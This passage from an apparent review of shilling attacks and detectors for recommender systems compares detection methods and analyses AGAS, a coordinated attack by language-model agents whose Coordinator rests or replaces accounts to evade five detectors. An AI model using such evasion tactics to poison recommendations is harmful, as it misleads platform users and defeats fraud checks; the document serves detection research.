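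Neither RDMA nor DegSim in this form works on data that records only clicks or purchases, because every recorded value is 1. No user's ratings deviate from the average, and correlations between ratings are undefined.

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds item titles and descriptions to the evidence. A behavioural check that needs little computation first picks out suspicious users. A language model then uses the titles and descriptions to judge whether each suspect's choices make sense together. The team fine-tuned a small model for this with reinforcement learning, and it worked against six types of attack and some that were new to it. Random filler items create mismatches that are visible even in click data. AgentSA's profiles probably contain far fewer, because a language model chose their items to suit one persona.

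### Resemblance among profiles

Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, argued that existing detectors had low precision and needed a lot of training data, and proposed two statistical methods that need no labelled examples. The better known of the two uses principal component analysis. Mehta and Nejdl (2009) gave a later account of this line of work in *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering*.

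Principal component analysis finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a table. In a table of users' ratings, these patterns are shared tastes, such as a liking for blockbusters over art films. Every user gets a coefficient for each pattern, and users with strong, common tastes get large ones. The detector plots users by their first two or three coefficients and flags those closest to zero.

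The method looks for fake accounts near zero, although it is said to rely on their similarity, because the main components follow large covariances rather than high correlations. Suppose two real readers both deviate from the average by 2, −2, 2 and −2 on four books. Their correlation is 1 and their covariance is 4. Two fake accounts with deviations of 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2 also have a correlation of 1, but their covariance is only 0.04. Accounts with filler ratings close to the average therefore get tiny coefficients. Profiles made from the same recipe all stay close to the average in the same way, so they end up in the same small region.

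Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, tested this detector on two MovieLens datasets and a dense part of the Netflix data. They added fake accounts equal to 5% of users, with fillers from the more popular 60% of films. The detector found at least 96% of average-attack profiles and all or nearly all random ones. (It does far worse against profiles that the attacker has deliberately made more diverse.)

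These detection rates depend on how many users the operator flags. Shams and Leith flagged the 10% of users nearest zero. On MovieLens-100K, that means flagging 99 of 990 accounts, although only 47 of the 990 were fake. Even a perfect ranking would wrongly flag 52 genuine users, or 5.5% of them, and without any attack the detector would flag 94. The calculation also needs a table with no empty cells. *A novel clustered-based detection method for shilling attack in private environments* gives this as a reason the method suits only dense data. MovieLens-100K is fairly dense by the standards of online shops, yet 94% of its cells are empty, so someone has to decide how to fill them.

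This detector picks up profiles built by the same method, whether or not anyone coordinated the accounts. Fifty independent profiles from an average attack therefore leave a strong trace, while a coordinated group may leave a weaker one if its organiser varies the profiles.

### Su, Zeng and Chen's group detector

Su and colleagues designed their detector for both of their attack scenarios. Each member rates all ten targets in the first scenario and only five in the second. Two members in the second scenario may share few or no targets, so directly comparing their profiles could miss the connection.

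They therefore compare the items first. Their algorithm calculates the Pearson correlation between every pair of items, then uses it to fill out each user's list of ratings:

$$w'_i=w_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\text{sim}(i,j)\,w_j$$

The weight $w_i$ is the user's rating of item $i$, or zero if the user has not rated it. A user who has rated one item thus also gets some weight on every similar item.

Suppose one member of the group gives 6 out of 6 to target A, and another gives 6 to target B. If we ignore their other ratings, the cosine similarity of their lists is 0. But other members have rated both targets alike, so the attack itself has created a correlation of 0.9 between A and B. After the spreading step, the first member has weights of 6 on A and 5.4 on B, and the second has 5.4 on A and 6 on B. Their similarity rises to 0.99, which exposes the two accounts.

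The algorithm then clusters users by their new similarities and discards clusters that are too small or too loosely connected. It treats all users in the remaining clusters as suspects and deletes their ratings.

Su and colleagues tested it on 259,233 ratings of 1,623 films by 2,000 users of the EachMovie service. They trained a user-based recommender on 200 of these users and the fake accounts, then tested it on the other 1,800. They measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings.

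| | Under attack | After removing suspects | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member rates all ten targets | 1.088 | 1.049 | 3.6% |
| Each member rates five of the ten | 1.085 | 1.047 | 3.5% |

The method was designed to cope with divided targets, and the improvement was indeed almost the same in both scenarios. But Su and colleagues do not report the error without an attack, though their experiment was meant to measure it, so we can't tell how much of the damage the algorithm repaired. It repaired nearly all of it if the clean error was 1.045, but left most of it if the clean error was 0.9. They also do not report how many fake accounts the algorithm found or how many genuine users it removed.

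Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to the target's ranking. One group's ten targets make up 0.6% of the films. If they also had 0.6% of the test ratings, correcting a three-point error on every one of those ratings would reduce the average error by only 0.018, less than half the reported improvement. With one group, much of the improvement would therefore have to come from deleting the random filler ratings that every fake account gave to the same hundred films. With several groups, the targets could account for more of it. In either case, the targets might have stayed on many users' recommendation lists.

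The spreading step relies mainly on the group having several targets. When a group promotes a single item, as in the AGAS experiments, the similarity has no second target to spread to, so any further links have to come from the filler items.

### Groups in an item's rating history

Later detectors use rating dates to narrow the search. Checking every possible group is impossible, because even 943 users form 444,153 pairs and far more groups of three or more. An item's rating history provides a much shorter list of candidates if the accounts promoting it tend to rate it at about the same time.

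*A novel clustered-based detection method for shilling attack in private environments* describes one such detector, which uses bisecting K-means clustering. The detector sorts each item's ratings by date and divides them at fixed intervals. Users who rated the item in the same interval form a candidate group. It gives each group a suspicion score based on how much attention its items receive and how active its users are. It then splits the groups into two clusters by score and keeps splitting a cluster in two until the most suspicious groups are separated from the rest. In tests on Netflix and Amazon data, it outperformed the detectors it was compared with.

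Dividing the rating history into fixed intervals works best when an item gets few ratings and the attack is sudden. If a book normally gets one rating a week, and 28 fake accounts rate it in the same week, the candidate group has about 29 members and nearly all are fake. If the book normally gets 500 ratings a week, the same accounts make up only 5% of the candidate group, and any score for the group mostly reflects real readers. A slow attack is also hard to detect. If the 28 accounts rated the first book one at a time over 28 weeks, it would get about two ratings a week. If genuine ratings arrive at random, 26% of weeks would have at least two even without an attack. However, the attacker would have to wait more than six months, and a platform could respond by using longer intervals.

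Several detectors choose the time intervals less rigidly or combine them with other evidence. *Item Anomaly Detection Based on Dynamic Partition for Time Series in Recommender Systems* divides the rating history dynamically instead of at fixed points. In *Shilling attack detection for recommender systems*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2018) look for suspicious periods in an item's ratings and estimate the credibility of groups of users. Shams and Leith note that such methods assume a short attack and depend on the choice of interval, and that one of them was tested only on items with at least 500 ratings. Most attack papers instead study attacks that promote unpopular items.

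Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting shilling groups in recommender systems based on hierarchical topic model*, apply a topic model, which normally infers a document's subjects from its words, to users' ratings. Each user's ratings serve as a document, and the inferred topics describe how that user rates. The detector forms candidate groups from accounts that gave similar ratings at similar times, calculates several indicators of suspicion from their topics, and separates the shilling groups with K-means clustering. It outperformed the methods it was compared with on Netflix and Amazon data. Its advantage over a method that uses dates alone is that accounts in the same interval must also behave alike to look suspicious.

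All of these methods need realistic dates to be tested fairly. In many attack experiments, the researchers append the fake profiles to a finished table of ratings and have to choose dates for them. Any timing detector will easily find fake ratings that all have the same date, but it will find almost no timing pattern if the dates are drawn at random from the whole history. In both cases, the detector's score reflects how the researchers chose the dates, regardless of whether the profiles are independent or coordinated.

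### Groups as dense parts of a network

Another family of detectors links accounts in a network if they have rated many of the same items, even if they never rated one in the same week. These detectors then look for parts of the network with unusually many links.

GAGE, which Zhang, Qu and colleagues published in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2020, uses graph embedding, which gives each user in a network a short vector that is similar to the vectors of nearby users. Clustering these vectors can reveal candidate groups, including accounts with no direct link. For example, if account 1 has items in common with account 2, and account 2 has other items in common with account 3, all three may get similar vectors.

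MD-CBA, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues published in *The Computer Journal* in 2023, combines several features of each user with an analysis of collusive behaviour, so it can use evidence from single profiles and from the relations between them. Nguyen and colleagues tested AGAS against two group-level detectors, GAGE and MD-CBA, and both largely failed to detect it. They explain that these detectors pick up overlap between users' histories. Even independent profiles overlap a lot if they draw on the same short list of bestsellers. Profiles in one of Wang, Wu and colleagues' strict groups share no fillers, so their only overlap is the target, which they also share with every genuine user who has rated it.

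Links between two accounts are weak evidence of a fake group because many arise by chance. Triangles, in which three accounts are all linked to one another, are much stronger evidence. Among 28 real users with a 5% chance of a link between any two, one would expect about 19 links and 0.4 triangles. If all 28 accounts are linked to one another, there are 378 links, 20 times as many as expected, and 3,276 triangles, 8,000 times as many as expected.

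*Group attack detection in recommender systems based on triangle dense subgraph mining* (2021) describes a detector that builds a network of related users and finds the parts that are dense in triangles. It expands these parts with personalised PageRank, which follows links at random from a starting set, regularly returns to that set, and adds the accounts it visits most. The detector then uses several indicators to assess how suspicious each resulting group is. It outperformed the other methods tested in the study on Amazon and Yelp data.

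Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting group shilling attacks in recommender systems*, look for dense blocks in a tensor, a table with more than two dimensions. A tensor of users, items and dates, for example, can show which accounts rated the same items at the same time. Yu and colleagues also use a neural network, because most earlier group detectors relied on hand-designed measures.

CopyCatch, a well-known detector of coordinated groups, comes from research on fraud in social networks. Beutel, Xu and colleagues presented it in 2013 to find lockstep behaviour among people who "like" pages on Facebook. It searches for at least $n$ users and $m$ pages such that each user has liked at least a share $\rho$ of the pages, and the likes for any one page all fall within a short period. That period can differ from page to page. When the paper appeared, Facebook was using CopyCatch on its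 network of more than a billion users.

The values of $m$ and $\rho$ determine which groups CopyCatch can find. If $m$ is 1, any page that suddenly becomes popular will qualify, so the method is useful only against groups with several targets in common. In Su and colleagues' second scenario, each member rates half of the targets. Setting $\rho$ to 0.5 would include every member if they acted at about the same time, but setting it to 0.8 would miss the full set of targets.

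FRAUDAR, by Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), does not need dates. It scores a set $S$ of users and items by the number of ratings between them, giving less weight to ratings of popular items:

$$g(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(u,i)\in S}\frac{1}{\log(d_i+c)}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of users and items combined, $d_i$ is the total number of ratings that item $i$ has received, and $c$ is a small constant. The algorithm starts with the whole network, repeatedly removes the user or item that contributes least, and returns the highest-scoring set found along the way. That set's score is always at least half the highest possible.

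Hooi and colleagues designed this measure to resist camouflage. Filler items lower an account's RDMA, which averages over the whole profile, but they do not lower $g$ for a fraudulent block, because its sum excludes ratings of items outside the block. On a Twitter network with 1.47 billion links, FRAUDAR found a block of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had tweets showing that they had used services that sell followers.

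A group that promotes one item leaves a much weaker trace than one that promotes many. Without FRAUDAR's popularity weights, 28 accounts rating one target produce 28 ratings among 29 accounts and items, or 0.97 each. If the accounts share ten targets, the density rises to 7.4. MovieLens-100K as a whole has 100,000 ratings among 2,625 users and films, or 38 each, so genuine film enthusiasts form a far denser block than either group. Weighting by popularity reduces this difference but does not eliminate it. FRAUDAR is therefore better suited to detecting followers or reviews sold in bulk, where the same accounts serve many customers, than the single-target attacks in most recommender research.

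### The target's learned vector

A push attack on matrix factorisation has to move the target item's vector. Shams and Leith's detector, item-vector deviation (IVD), checks how far each new block of ratings would move that vector, rather than classifying accounts.

If $V$ is the item's current vector, and a block of new ratings $y$ comes from users whose vectors form the matrix $X$, the shift is

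$$\hat V-V=A^{-1}X\,(I+X^{\top}A^{-1}X)^{-1}\,(y-X^{\top}V).$$

The matrix $A$ summarises the users who have already rated the item, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The last bracket is the difference between the new users' ratings and the ratings the model would have predicted for them. If the new users rate the item as predicted, this difference is zero and the item does not move.

The formula is easier to understand when every vector is a single number and every user's is 1. Ignoring a small correction term in $A$, if $m$ accounts give a rating of $r$ to an item with $n$ earlier ratings and a predicted rating of $v$, the shift is

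$$\frac{m}{n+m}\,(r-v).$$

For an item with a predicted rating of 2 and fake ratings of 5, this gives the following results.

| Earlier ratings | 10 fake ratings | 50 fake ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

IVD picks one cluster of users as a reference and measures the item's distance from it. If a block of ratings would increase this distance by more than a threshold, the platform leaves the block out of training. The accounts stay and can still receive recommendations. The choice of reference affects the result because the rule does not exclude ratings that move the item closer to the reference cluster, however large the move. Shams and Leith suggest changing or combining the reference clusters in future versions.

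They tested the method on the same three datasets and averaged the results across 50 targets. Fake accounts amounted to 5% of users, and each rated 10% of the films, chosen from the most popular 20%. They tested random attacks, average attacks and attacks using profiles that imitate one cluster of users. In each cell below, the first figure is the detection rate when fake accounts give the target the top rating, and the second is the detection rate when they give it one point less.

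| Dataset | Average attack | Random attack | Cluster attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 0.90 |
| MovieLens-1M | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.83 |
| Netflix | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The lower target rating makes detection harder because it moves the vector less. In the simple formula, a rating of 4 instead of 5 reduces the shift by a third, which also weakens the attack. The change had a larger effect on an older detector that uses only the prediction error for each item. On MovieLens-100K, its detection rate for average attacks fell from 1.00 to 0.51.

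On the two MovieLens datasets, IVD detected every attack that used the top rating while wrongly rejecting fewer than 10% of genuine blocks of ratings. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected about 80% of average attacks and 60% of random attacks that used the lower rating. To detect nearly all of the lower-rating attacks, it had to reject about 35% of genuine blocks. These percentages are for blocks of ratings, so they can't be compared with false-alarm rates for users.

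In these tests, each block was either all fake or all genuine, but a real attack may be mixed with ordinary activity. In the simple formula, 50 fake ratings move an item with 100 earlier ratings by 1.0, while a block of 25 fake and 25 genuine ratings moves it by only 0.5. An attacker who spreads the ratings over time could make each block look less suspicious, although their combined effect would be about the same. To detect this, a platform would have to compare the vector with an older reference as well as with the last update.

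IVD failed to detect attacks by fewer than 1% of users, or about nine accounts on MovieLens-100K. Shams and Leith argue that such small attacks barely move the item, so missing them does little harm. Their argument is reasonable for the items they tested, which had at least 20 to 25 genuine ratings from every cluster of users, but much weaker for tail items. In the simple formula, 10 fake ratings move an item with 10 earlier ratings more than five times as far as one with 100.

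The method cannot protect tail items directly, because it needs genuine ratings to establish where an item belongs. Shams and Leith propose that platforms get early ratings from critics or randomly chosen users and keep unprompted ratings out of training until an item has enough trusted ones. This would block most attacks on new and obscure items, including those on the unpopular films in the main AGAS experiment. However, honest unprompted ratings would also be ignored until then, and some obscure items might never collect enough trusted ratings.

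### Which traces a plan can remove

Group detectors find accounts with common traces, whether or not the accounts have a common plan, so their name is slightly misleading. They may catch fifty profiles that an attacker wrote independently but uploaded on the same afternoon, and miss a group whose organiser scheduled its members to act weeks apart.

| Trace | Detectors that use it | Lone account | Independent profiles | Coordinated group |
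|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual rating of the target | RDMA, RD-TIA, IVD | Present, but too small for IVD | Present | Present |
| Same recipe | Principal components | Weak | Strong with simple recipes | Weaker if the organiser varies the profiles |
| Common fillers | DegSim, GAGE, triangles | Absent | Strong if the recipe reuses bestsellers | The organiser can limit it |
| Several common targets | Su and colleagues, CopyCatch, FRAUDAR | Absent | Present if all promote the same set | Weaker if members divide the targets |
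| Timing | Bisecting K-means, CopyCatch | Absent | Strong if added all at once | The organiser can spread it out |

Coordination gives the attacker the most control over the last four traces and little over the first. The accounts can rate the target slightly lower or promote it more slowly, but the attack fails if their ratings never change the item's ranking. An item-based detector with enough genuine ratings should therefore be harder for a group to evade than one that compares accounts, though Shams and Leith did not test theirs against a coordinated group.

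## Weighing ranking gain against the risk of detection

A planned group can avoid some of the patterns that independent accounts repeat, but doing so may reduce its ranking gain or leave new traces. *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?* (Feng, Yang and colleagues) describes attacks that stay hidden partly by limiting the resources they use. An attack that uses fewer resources usually promotes its target less.

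### Too much overlap and too little

Suppose an attacker adds 28 accounts to MovieLens-100K, and each rates 50 of the 1,682 films as fillers. If every account picks its films at random, two of them share

$$\frac{50\times 50}{1682}\approx 1.5$$

films on average. If every account instead rates the same five bestsellers and picks the other 45 at random, the average rises to 6.2.

Real users also overlap more than random profiles do, because their tastes cluster. In a rough model where each real user rates 25 of the 200 most popular films and 25 of the rest, two users share 3.5 films on average. The table adds a strict group, whose members share only the target, and shows how many of the 378 pairs of accounts have no filler in common.

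| How the 28 profiles are built | Fillers shared by two profiles, on average | Pairs sharing none |
|---|---|---|
| Strict group | 0 | 378 |
| At random | 1.5 | 82 |
| Like the real users in the model | 3.5 | 7 |
| Five bestsellers plus random films | 6.2 | 0 |

A detector that flags only high overlap would catch the bestseller profiles but miss the strict group. A detector that compares overlap with the normal level could catch both, because among 28 real people with 50 ratings each, at least two would almost always have rated the same film. It would have to compare accounts with similar numbers of ratings, since real users who have rated only a few films often have none in common.

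AGAS guards against only one of these risks. Its Coordinator measures the largest overlap between any two accounts in a round and treats a high value as a warning, but it never counts a low value against the group. The accounts choose popular or related fillers, so some overlap probably remains, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report how much, or how it compares with overlap among real users.

### A burst of ratings on one film

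Varying the fillers does not hide the attackers' ratings of the target. If nine new accounts rate a film that had 18 ratings, its count rises by half, to 27. The same nine accounts would raise the count for *Toy Story*, which has 452 ratings, by only 2%.

Spreading the nine fake ratings over several months would remove the sudden jump, but a third of the film's 27 raters would still be fake. Because those nine accounts are less than 1% of all accounts on the site, they are much easier to find among the raters of one suspicious film than by searching every account. The platform could also count how many pairs of those raters have no other film in common. If the nine belong to a strict group, there are at least 36 such pairs out of 351, whereas the model above predicts about six among 27 real users.

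AGAS treats an abnormal spike in the target's activity as a reason to slow down or change strategy. An attacker could go further and have fewer accounts rate the target, but this reduces the ranking gain. In the MovieLens-100K tests in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, with fake accounts equal to 5% of users, the study's own attack gained 12.6 per thousand when every fake account rated the target, but only 3.9 when it chose items by its usual scoring and didn't have to include the target. The random, bandwagon and PGA attacks gained practically nothing when they didn't have to include it.

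### Variety as a disguise

Making an attack harder to detect can sometimes also make it more effective. *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems* (Cheng and Hurley, 2009) examines recommenders that sort users into clusters and base predictions on them. Researchers had thought these systems fairly robust, but the paper argues that earlier tests used attacks that did not target the systems' weaknesses. Fifty nearly identical accounts may all fall into one cluster and have little influence outside it, so an attacker does better with profiles that differ from one another.

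The same variety weakens detection by principal component analysis. Cheng and Hurley found that an attacker could easily hide diverse profiles from this detector while keeping the attack effective. Their result concerns variety, which does not require joint planning. Fifty independent profiles can differ if each imitates a different kind of user.

Five years later, *Unsupervised detection of obfuscated diverse attacks in recommender systems* (2014) presented a detector for these profiles. It calculates the covariance between each pair of profiles, which measures how far their ratings move together, and separates fake accounts from genuine ones with high accuracy. This probably works because, as in the overlap example, real users resemble one another to some degree and profiles designed to be different do not. The detector was built for this particular attack, so its accuracy does not show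 that every form of variety can be detected.

The 2021 study of deep-learning recommenders gives some evidence that planned variety can also improve ranking. Its attack builds fake profiles in sequence and makes each filler less likely to be chosen again after it has been used. This is a mild version of the rationing in Wang, Wu and colleagues' groups. On MovieLens-100K, with about 47 fake accounts, the most common filler appeared 13 times. The attack promoted random targets better with some rationing than with none, but too much rationing weakened it, presumably because later profiles had to use less helpful films.

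### AGAS against five detectors

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether five detectors could find the accounts used in AGAS and three earlier attacks. BaseDetect uses statistics of single profiles, DHAGCN uses a graph of users, and PCASelectUsers is Mehta and Nejdl's principal-component method. GAGE and MD-CBA look for groups.

The results use four scores. Recall is the share of fake accounts that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that is high only if both are high. Accuracy is the share of all accounts that the detector classifies correctly. The table gives F1 on MovieLens-100K.

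| Detector | PoisonRec | AgentSA | AgentAttack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseDetect | 0.917 | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.352 |
| DHAGCN | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.874 | 0.340 |
| PCASelectUsers | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.832 | 0.330 |
| GAGE | 0.720 | 0.922 | 0.818 | 0.333 |
| MD-CBA | 0.707 | 0.927 | 0.802 | 0.325 |

The results are similar on the other four datasets, where F1 ranges from 0.29 to 0.35 for AGAS and from 0.67 to 0.93 for the other attacks.

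Joint planning alone does not explain this gap. On MovieLens-100K, the five detectors average an F1 of 0.90 against AgentSA, whose accounts are almost independent, compared with 0.84 against AgentAttack and 0.82 against PoisonRec, which are both jointly planned. The group detectors find AgentSA much more easily than PoisonRec, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' explanation that accounts generated from one prompt have similar histories. But the single-profile detector finds PoisonRec slightly more easily.

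Nguyen and colleagues attribute AGAS's low scores to how it divides the work among accounts and rounds. They also drew two-dimensional maps of the users' histories, in which AGAS accounts were scattered among real users while accounts from the other attacks formed tighter clusters. Such maps distort distances, so they are weaker evidence than the detector scores.

The choice of detectors may also favour AGAS. The Coordinator decides which accounts to rest or replace by scoring each one on its share of extreme ratings, whether it has clearly promoted the target, and how many of its items other fake accounts have rated. Nguyen and colleagues describe the detectors they tested as using closely related evidence, namely profile statistics, graph neighbourhoods, principal components and overlap between users. They did not test a detector that tracks changes in the target itself, such as Shams and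 Leith's item-vector method.

### What the scores imply about genuine users

Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many genuine accounts the detectors wrongly flagged, or how many they examined for each fake one. Both can be worked out from the published scores. Write $R$ for recall, $P$ for precision, $A$ for accuracy and $n$ for the number of genuine accounts per fake account. For every fake account in the test, the detector wrongly flags

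$$b=\frac{R(1-P)}{P}$$

genuine ones. Accuracy is then $(R+n-b)/(1+n)$, which gives

$$n=\frac{A-R+b}{1-A},\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{b}{n}.$$

For BaseDetect on MovieLens-100K, the AGAS scores are 0.385 for accuracy, 0.345 for recall and 0.360 for precision. The PoisonRec scores are 0.942, 0.920 and 0.915. In the table below, the recall column comes from the paper, and the other two columns are calculated from the formulas.

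| Attack | Recall | Genuine accounts per fake | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonRec | 92.0% | 1.9 | 4.6% |
| AgentSA | 90.5% | 2.0 | 5.4% |
| AgentAttack | 89.2% | 1.8 | 6.8% |
| AGAS | 34.5% | 1.1 | 58% |

The same calculation for the other four detectors on this dataset gives false-alarm rates of 52% to 59% in the AGAS tests and 2% to 9% in the rest, a difference too large to be explained by rounding.

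The large change in the false-alarm rate is strange, because genuine users do not behave differently when the attack changes, and a detector with a fixed rule should flag roughly the same ones each time. Nguyen and colleagues may have trained a separate detector for each attack. The 2021 study did this, and the first stage of its detector flagged 1.1% of genuine users when trained on random profiles and 14.1% when trained on the study's own attack. But separate training would not easily explain why BaseDetect flagged real users more often than fake ones, because training on AGAS profiles should have taught it how they differ from real ones.

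Alternatively, each detector may flag a set number of accounts. In all four tests, BaseDetect flagged about as many accounts as there were fakes, including 1.01 per fake for PoisonRec and 0.96 for AGAS. With such a quota, the detector would flag a genuine account for every fake it missed, which would explain why false alarms rise as recall falls. But a quota would not explain why the detector does worse than chance, since flagging the same number of accounts at random would have caught 46% of the AGAS fakes.

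A detector that scores below chance is picking up a difference between fake and genuine accounts but labelling them the wrong way round. If BaseDetect's verdicts were reversed, it would catch 65.5% of AGAS accounts and wrongly flag 42% of genuine users. The difference here may be that AGAS accounts are closer to the average than most genuine users are. But a platform could not simply reverse the detector, because it would then miss 92% of PoisonRec accounts.

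The accuracy figures may also be wrong. If the AGAS test had the same 1.9 genuine accounts per fake as the PoisonRec test, its recall and precision would imply a false-alarm rate of 33%. The detector would then flag fake and genuine accounts about equally often, as if at random, and its accuracy would be about 0.56 instead of 0.385. This is easier to believe than five different detectors all flagging genuine accounts more often than fake ones. Averaging the scores over fake and genuine accounts would change the calculation, but an average recall of 0.345 would still be below the 0.5 expected by chance.

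BaseDetect fails against AGAS whether AGAS accounts look more normal than real users or only as normal. It is still uncertain which is true, and a table of correct and incorrect decisions for each test would settle it.

### Precision when fake accounts are rare

The scores for the other attacks also need care. Fake accounts made up about 35% of the PoisonRec test, a far higher prevalence than most platforms would expect. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend directly on prevalence, but precision does. If a share $\pi$ of all accounts is fake and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

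$$\text{precision}=\frac{R\pi}{R\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

The table applies BaseDetect's recall of 92% and calculated false-alarm rate of 4.6% for PoisonRec to a site with 100,000 accounts.

| Prevalence | Fake accounts flagged | Genuine users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 32,200 | 3,000 | 91% |
| 10% | 9,200 | 4,150 | 69% |
| 3% | 2,760 | 4,470 | 38% |
| 1% | 920 | 4,570 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 4,610 | 2% |

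When 1% of accounts are fake, five out of six accounts the detector flags belong to real people, even though its F1 was 0.917 in the published test. Mehta pointed out this problem of low precision in 2007. At this prevalence, the platform would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half of the flagged accounts to be fake, and about 0.1% for 90% of them to be fake. Both figures assume that recall stays at 92%, but a stricter threshold would normally miss more fakes.

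For AGAS, the calculated false-alarm rate of 58% gives a precision of 0.6% if 1% of accounts are fake. The platform would flag 345 fake accounts and about 57,000 genuine users, so a flagged account would be less likely to be fake than one picked at random. If the false-alarm rate is really 33%, precision is about 1%, and a flagged account is about as likely to be fake as one picked at random.

A platform that deleted every flagged account would therefore harm many more customers than attackers, even in the PoisonRec case. Milder options are to leave the suspects' ratings out of training, send the most suspicious accounts to a human reviewer, or delete an account only when other evidence supports doing so. However, wrongly excluded users lose their personalised recommendations, as Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018) note in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*. They suggest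 showing these users popular items instead.

Narrowing the search before running the detector also helps. In the burst example, nine of the film's 27 raters (33%) are fake. With the PoisonRec figures, BaseDetect would flag about eight of those nine accounts and one of the 18 real raters, so its precision would be about 91%. The platform first has to notice the film, and films also attract bursts of genuine ratings, for instance after a television showing. But a mistake at that stage affects only the raters of one film rather than 4.6% of the whole site.

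### Measuring the gain after removal

Detection scores and hit rates are hard to weigh against each other when they appear in separate tables. Recall counts every fake account equally, but accounts in a coordinated group may contribute very unequally to the attack. Suppose ten of 28 fake accounts have promoted the target and the rest have only rated ordinary items. A detector that flags any ten of the 28 has a recall of 36%, but flagging them removes all the fake ratings of the target if they are the promoters and none if they are all from the rest. AGAS gives the promoting role to its least suspicious accounts, so a recall of 34.5% might leave most of the attack in place.

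The ranking gain that remains after the platform removes flagged accounts combines both results in one number. To measure it, an evaluator sets the detector's threshold on genuine users so that it flags a chosen share of them, $f$. The evaluator then adds the fake profiles, removes every flagged account from the training data, retrains the recommender and measures the target's hit rate. The gain is

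$$G(f)=\text{HR}_{\text{attack}}(f)-\text{HR}_{\text{clean}}(f).$$

The second term comes from running the same detector, with the same threshold, on data without an attack, because removing genuine users can also change the target's hit rate, especially if some of them are among the few who rated the target. Both hit rates should cover the same genuine test users, including any the detector flagged. Otherwise the result could change merely because different people are counted.

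The next table uses invented numbers to show how a report might look for 943 genuine users and 28 fake accounts. Gains are per thousand users.

| False-alarm rate | Genuine users flagged | Independent fakes left | Independent gain | Group fakes left | Group gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 28 | 12 | 28 | 15 |
| 1% | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 5% | 47 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 4 |

In this example, coordination adds 3 per thousand when the platform removes no profiles, 7 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 3 at 5%. Most of the advantage at 1% comes from evading the detector. A platform can read the row for the false-alarm rate it is willing to accept. In other cases, a group could gain more than independent profiles without removal but less with it, because the detector catches a few accounts on which the whole plan depends.

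### Studies that come close

Three attack studies removed flagged accounts and measured the hit rate again, but none of them set the false-alarm rate in advance. The detector in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* flags suspects with a trained classifier and then, like RD-TIA, clears those who did not give an apparent target the top rating. The table gives the paper's results for random targets on MovieLens-100K, with fake accounts equal to 5% of users. Gains are increases in hit rate over the no-attack rate of 2.5 per thousand, and are also given per thousand.

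| Attack | Gain before removal | Gain after removal | Fakes missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.3 | −0.5 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Bandwagon | 5.6 | −0.6 | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| PGA | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| The study's own attack | 12.6 | 4.2 | 23.4% | 12.9% |

The detector removed almost every random profile and no genuine users, so the hit rate should have returned to 2.5. It was 2.0 instead, which suggests that differences of about 0.5 are random error. PGA's remaining gain is therefore hard to distinguish from zero, while a third of the gain from the study's own attack clearly remained.

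That attack gained about twice as much as PGA before the platform removed suspected accounts, and seven times as much afterwards. Even this probably understates its advantage, because the platform wrongly removed about 122 genuine users to stop it and only about five to stop PGA. If wrongful removals had been limited to five, the detector would have had to be less strict against the stronger attack and would probably have missed more of its accounts. The step that clears suspects contributed to the difference in wrongful removals. It works well when only a few genuine users are suspected, but with 133 of them, many ordinary films had enough top ratings to look like targets, and the detector cleared only about eleven people.

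Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, also removed flagged accounts and retested. On Yelp data, their best-performing attack with fake accounts equal to 0.5% of users raised the hit rate about 150-fold, and the rate was still 47 times the no-attack rate after removal. With fake accounts equal to 5% of users, every attack they tested still reached more than 40% of users after removal. They report how many fake accounts the detector missed but not its false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell whether a somewhat stricter threshold would have stopped these attacks.

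The 2018 study of graph-based recommenders by Fang, Yang and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison, because the false-alarm rates happen to be nearly equal across attacks. With fake accounts equal to 5% of users, those rates range from 4.5% to 4.9% across five attacks on film data and from 6.9% to 7.3% on Amazon video data. After detected accounts were removed, the study's own attack, designed for the recommender under test, had a hit rate of 10.9 per thousand on the film data, and the next best had 3.2. On the video data, the rates were 179 and 153 per thousand. The detector missed about as many of this attack's accounts as it did for some of the simpler attacks, so the lead after removal comes mainly from how well the surviving accounts promote the target.

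All three studies trained their detectors on labelled examples of the attack to be detected. The 2018 study used 150 fake and 150 genuine users, the 2020 study 800 of each, and the 2021 study 300 of each. A platform facing a new attack would have no such examples and would probably detect less of it.

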